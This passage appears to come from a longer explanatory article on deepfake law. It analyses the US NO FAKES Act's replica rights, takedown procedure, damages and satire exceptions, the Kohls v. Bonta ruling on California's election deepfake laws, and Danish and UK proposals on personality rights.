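The NO FAKES Act, which Congress has not passed, would cover invented speech. The version that went through committee in June, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give each person the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It defines a digital replica as a new, highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. The definition applies only if the individual did not give the performance shown or if someone materially altered its fundamental character.

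Both the mayor's clip and the fake Carney announcement about older vehicles, which put a cloned voice over real footage, would meet this definition. A video of an invented spokesperson for the water company would not, because it shows no real person. The maker would not be liable if the character resembled a private person purely by coincidence.

The right belongs to the person depicted, who may license it but cannot sell it during their lifetime. A licence must be written and signed, describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and last no more than ten years. A child's licence may last no more than five years and needs a court's approval. Under these rules, Meta could not easily rely on Sam Altman's permission for Sora users to generate him. Its better argument would be that the clip of Altman in a furry suit was satire, which the bill exempts.

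After a person's death, their heirs would hold the right for ten years. They could renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they showed recent authorised public use. Martin Luther King Jr. died in April 1968, so his family could hold the right until April 2038 at the latest, and only if they registered it within 90 days of the law taking effect.

The bill makes people liable for publishing or distributing a replica, but not for generating one in private. Someone who is not an online service is liable only if they know that the clip is an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoid finding out. A resident who believes the mayor's clip is real and forwards it would therefore not be liable. A forger could not escape liability by labelling the clip as unauthorised or made with AI, because the bill does not allow such a notice as a defence.

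The bill also covers tools "primarily designed" to produce replicas of specifically identified people without permission. These would include many of the adapted models that users once shared on Civitai, each built to reproduce one real person. General-purpose video generators would not be covered, and the bill protects companies that supply them from liability for what users publish. A developer could therefore release a capable open-weight model without a filter and not be liable to the mayor under this law, unless it promoted the model as a way to imitate particular people.

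### Notices, copies and damages

To have the clip removed, the mayor would send the platform's designated agent a signed notice identifying the clip and stating a good-faith belief that it was unauthorised and that no exception applied. The platform would avoid liability by removing the clip as soon as technologically and practically feasible. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill sets no deadline in hours.

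A platform that mainly hosts users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that matched the clip's digital fingerprint. The bill defines a fingerprint as an identifier so specific that a false match is effectively impossible. An ordinary hash meets that definition but won't match altered copies, so the mayor might have to send a new notice for each cropped or re-encoded version.

Apart from the duty to remove matching copies, the committee text of the NO FAKES Act expressly creates no duty for platforms to look for replicas. This contradicts Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026), which reported that platforms would have to monitor all AI-generated likenesses.

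The mayor could also ask a court clerk to order the platform to disclose information identifying whoever posted the clip. This would help against a neighbour with an ordinary account, but it would do little against the people behind the Carney advertisements, who presumably did not register their pages under their own names.

The bill sets minimum damages, which the injured person can claim without proving any financial loss.

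| Who published the replica | Minimum damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that did not make that effort | $5,000 per display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |
| Another company or organisation | $25,000 per work |

The injured person could instead claim their actual losses plus the publisher's profits, if the total were higher. A platform that ignored its duties would reach the $750,000 limit after 150 displays, far fewer than the views the fake Carney announcement drew. For a private person, the fixed sums matter more than the upper limit. A teacher could recover $5,000 from the pupil's family or the stranger who published a clip, regardless of the commercial value of the teacher's face. A successful claimant would also recover legal fees.

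Skene would still have no claim under the bill. Only the person depicted, others who hold the right, a child's parent or guardian, and companies with exclusive contracts with recording artists could sue. This would let a record label sue over a fake song, but not someone who lost her savings to a fake prime minister. The bill might still help people like Skene indirectly if the person depicted sent notices quickly enough to get the advertisements removed, but that would be difficult on Facebook, where Lavigne and colleagues found new pages appearing daily.

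### Election deepfakes and the courts

More than twenty US states have laws on deepfakes in elections, and California's have produced the best-known court rulings. In July 2024 the political satirist Christopher Kohls posted a parody Kamala Harris campaign advertisement in which a cloned voice mocked her candidacy. That September Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2839, which allowed lawsuits over materially deceptive election content, and AB 2655, which required large platforms to block or label it. Kohls challenged both laws in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The video platform Rumble, the satirical site The Babylon Bee and X brought similar challenges.

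In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 while the case continued, and in August 2025 he ruled against both laws. He held that Section 230 barred California from imposing the platform duties in AB 2655, and that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. Because AB 2839 regulated speech based on its content, California had to show that the law served a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means, which it did not do.

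Mendez accepted that the state has a strong interest in fair elections. But the law went beyond defamation and fraud to cover content merely likely to harm a candidate's prospects, and it let people sue who had not been harmed. It also required a label on satire so large that it would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. Mendez considered counter-speech a less restrictive answer to many political fakes.

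The ruling does not bind courts in other states, and it leaves room for narrower laws. In American courts, a statement does not lose protection merely because it is false, so a law has a better chance if it also requires a recognised harm. For example, a state could punish someone who knowingly publishes a fake clip of an election official giving the wrong voting date. It could also let a defamed candidate sue without giving every viewer that right. Rules that make campaigns disclose AI use in their own paid advertisements are also easier to defend, because courts have long accepted disclosure rules for campaign spending.

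The NO FAKES Act would avoid Section 230, one of the obstacles that defeated California, by classifying the replica right as intellectual property, which Section 230 does not cover. It would also leave state laws on election-related replicas in place, but both those laws and the Act itself would remain open to First Amendment challenges. Its supporters can point to a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court let a human cannonball sue a television station that had broadcast his whole act. Because that case involved a performer's livelihood, it is weaker support for a right that a politician could use against critics.

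### Satire and wrongful removal

The bill exempts replicas in genuine news and public affairs coverage if they are relevant to the story, so a newspaper could show the mayor's clip in an article exposing it as fake. The bill also exempts commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody when the use is "consistent with the public interest". Documentaries and biographical works may use replicas unless this gives the false impression of an authentic recording. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit material.

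Cruz told the Senate that he was not satisfied and asked whether the law could reach AI videos like those President Trump shares, or satire from sites such as The Onion. The more serious problem is that a platform would usually decide before any court did, though a vague phrase such as "consistent with the public interest" also invites argument. Amy Bos of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, said the bill gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

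The arithmetic supports her. Suppose that a platform receives a notice about a parody of the mayor and its lawyers see a 5% chance that a court would find the clip unlawful. If the platform leaves it up, the expected damages are:

0.05 × $25,000 = $1,250

If the court also found that the platform had not made a good-faith effort to comply, the figure would be 0.05 × $750,000, or $37,500. The platform would owe nothing under the bill if it removed the clip, and few parodies earn a platform anything close to $1,250. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed that a clip was not a digital replica. But a realistic parody of the mayor is a digital replica defended as satire, and the limit does not clearly cover a platform that reasonably but wrongly believed a clip was satire.

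The person who posted the parody could send a counter-notice, but it would need a notarized signature, consent to be sued in federal court, and contact details that the platform would pass to the mayor. An anonymous satirist would therefore have to give up their anonymity. The platform could then choose to restore the clip, but no sooner than 14 days later, which is a long time in an election campaign.

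Someone could also misuse the procedure against genuine footage. The mayor could claim that a real recording of an embarrassing admission was a replica and ask platforms to remove it, using the law to exploit the liar's dividend.

Supporters have a good answer to part of this. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a clip in a notice would owe at least $25,000, and so would anyone who fails to consider in good faith whether an exception applies. Copyright law has relied on notices and counter-notices for decades without ending online parody. A false warning about tap water does most of its damage within hours, so leaving every disputed clip online until a judge ruled would give the mayor almost no protection.

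The risk therefore depends largely on who posted the clip. The penalty for a false notice will protect The Onion, which has lawyers, more than an anonymous account whose owner is unlikely to sue. Congress could reduce that imbalance by extending the protection for reasonable mistakes to satire and news, and by letting platforms restore a clip sooner if they label it. Neither change would weaken the mayor's case against a forger who presents a clip as real.

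### The bill in Congress

Members of Congress reintroduced the NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026, the fourth time it has been introduced in about three years, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, sponsors the bill, with seven Democratic and eight Republican co-sponsors. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June, but four senators from both parties raised concerns, mostly about free speech.

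TikTok and YouTube support the bill, as do the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the RIAA, which represents American record companies. The support of two large platforms weakens the claim that the bill would be unworkable for them. It is weaker evidence about smaller services, which cannot easily afford fingerprinting systems or lawyers to assess parodies. Senator Alex Padilla asked for obligations better suited to platforms of different sizes.

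Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that in June the White House was discussing a deal to block state AI laws in exchange for passing the replica bill, a children's online safety bill and age verification rules. The replica bill would override some state claims but keep those that existed on 2 January 2025, including Tennessee's. NetChoice objects that companies would therefore still lack a uniform national rule.

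On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected on free-speech grounds but offered to work with her. Raw Story reported that Coons called the bill the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". The bill met another objection in the Senate in November. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

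### Denmark and the United Kingdom

In 2025 Denmark proposed adding a similar right to its copyright law. The law firm Harbottle & Lewis, in *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights*, describes a bill that would let people own copyright in their face, body and voice. "Copyright" is a loose term here, because a person's face is not an artistic work they created. The draft would require people to get consent before publishing a realistic digital imitation of someone else, and the protection would last until 50 years after the imitated person's death. Satire and parody would generally be exempt.

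The approach would help private people because it does not depend on fame or commercial value. It would also fit EU rules, which already require platforms to provide a way to report illegal content. A Danish mayor could report a clip as unlawful without first proving that it was defamatory or fraudulent.

The UK has no specific right over the use of a person's face or voice. People have to rely on other legal claims, such as passing off, which protects a business or celebrity against false suggestions of endorsement. A well-known actor could use it against a fake advertisement, but it offers little to a teacher with no commercial reputation. In March 2026 a House of Lords committee recommended new legal protection against unauthorised digital replicas, according to the law firm Ashfords in *AI, copyright and digital replicas* (2026).

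The government's reply was cautious. Its report on copyright and AI, published on 18 March, accepted that existing law may not deal adequately with digital replicas. According to Macfarlanes, it promised to explore options that could include a personality right. The government also planned a summer consultation on replicas, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*. But Clifford Chance's *Minding your personal business* (2026) notes that the report did not propose legislation at that stage.

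On 30 November the actors' union Equity published an open letter urging Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy to go further. More than 6,000 people signed it, including Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet, according to Bryant's *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* (2026). The letter calls for "personality rights" that would let people object to unauthorised AI replicas. The signatories want these rights to cover politicians and the public as well as performers, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

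The letter states that "there are no protections in place", which is close to the truth for most private people, but celebrities have some protection. The rights it proposes would also go further than the American bill, covering mannerisms and movement as well as appearance and voice. Software can copy a person's speaking habits, which helps explain the request. But many people share a gesture or a way of walking, so courts would find it harder to decide whether a clip had copied one person's manner than whether it had copied a face.
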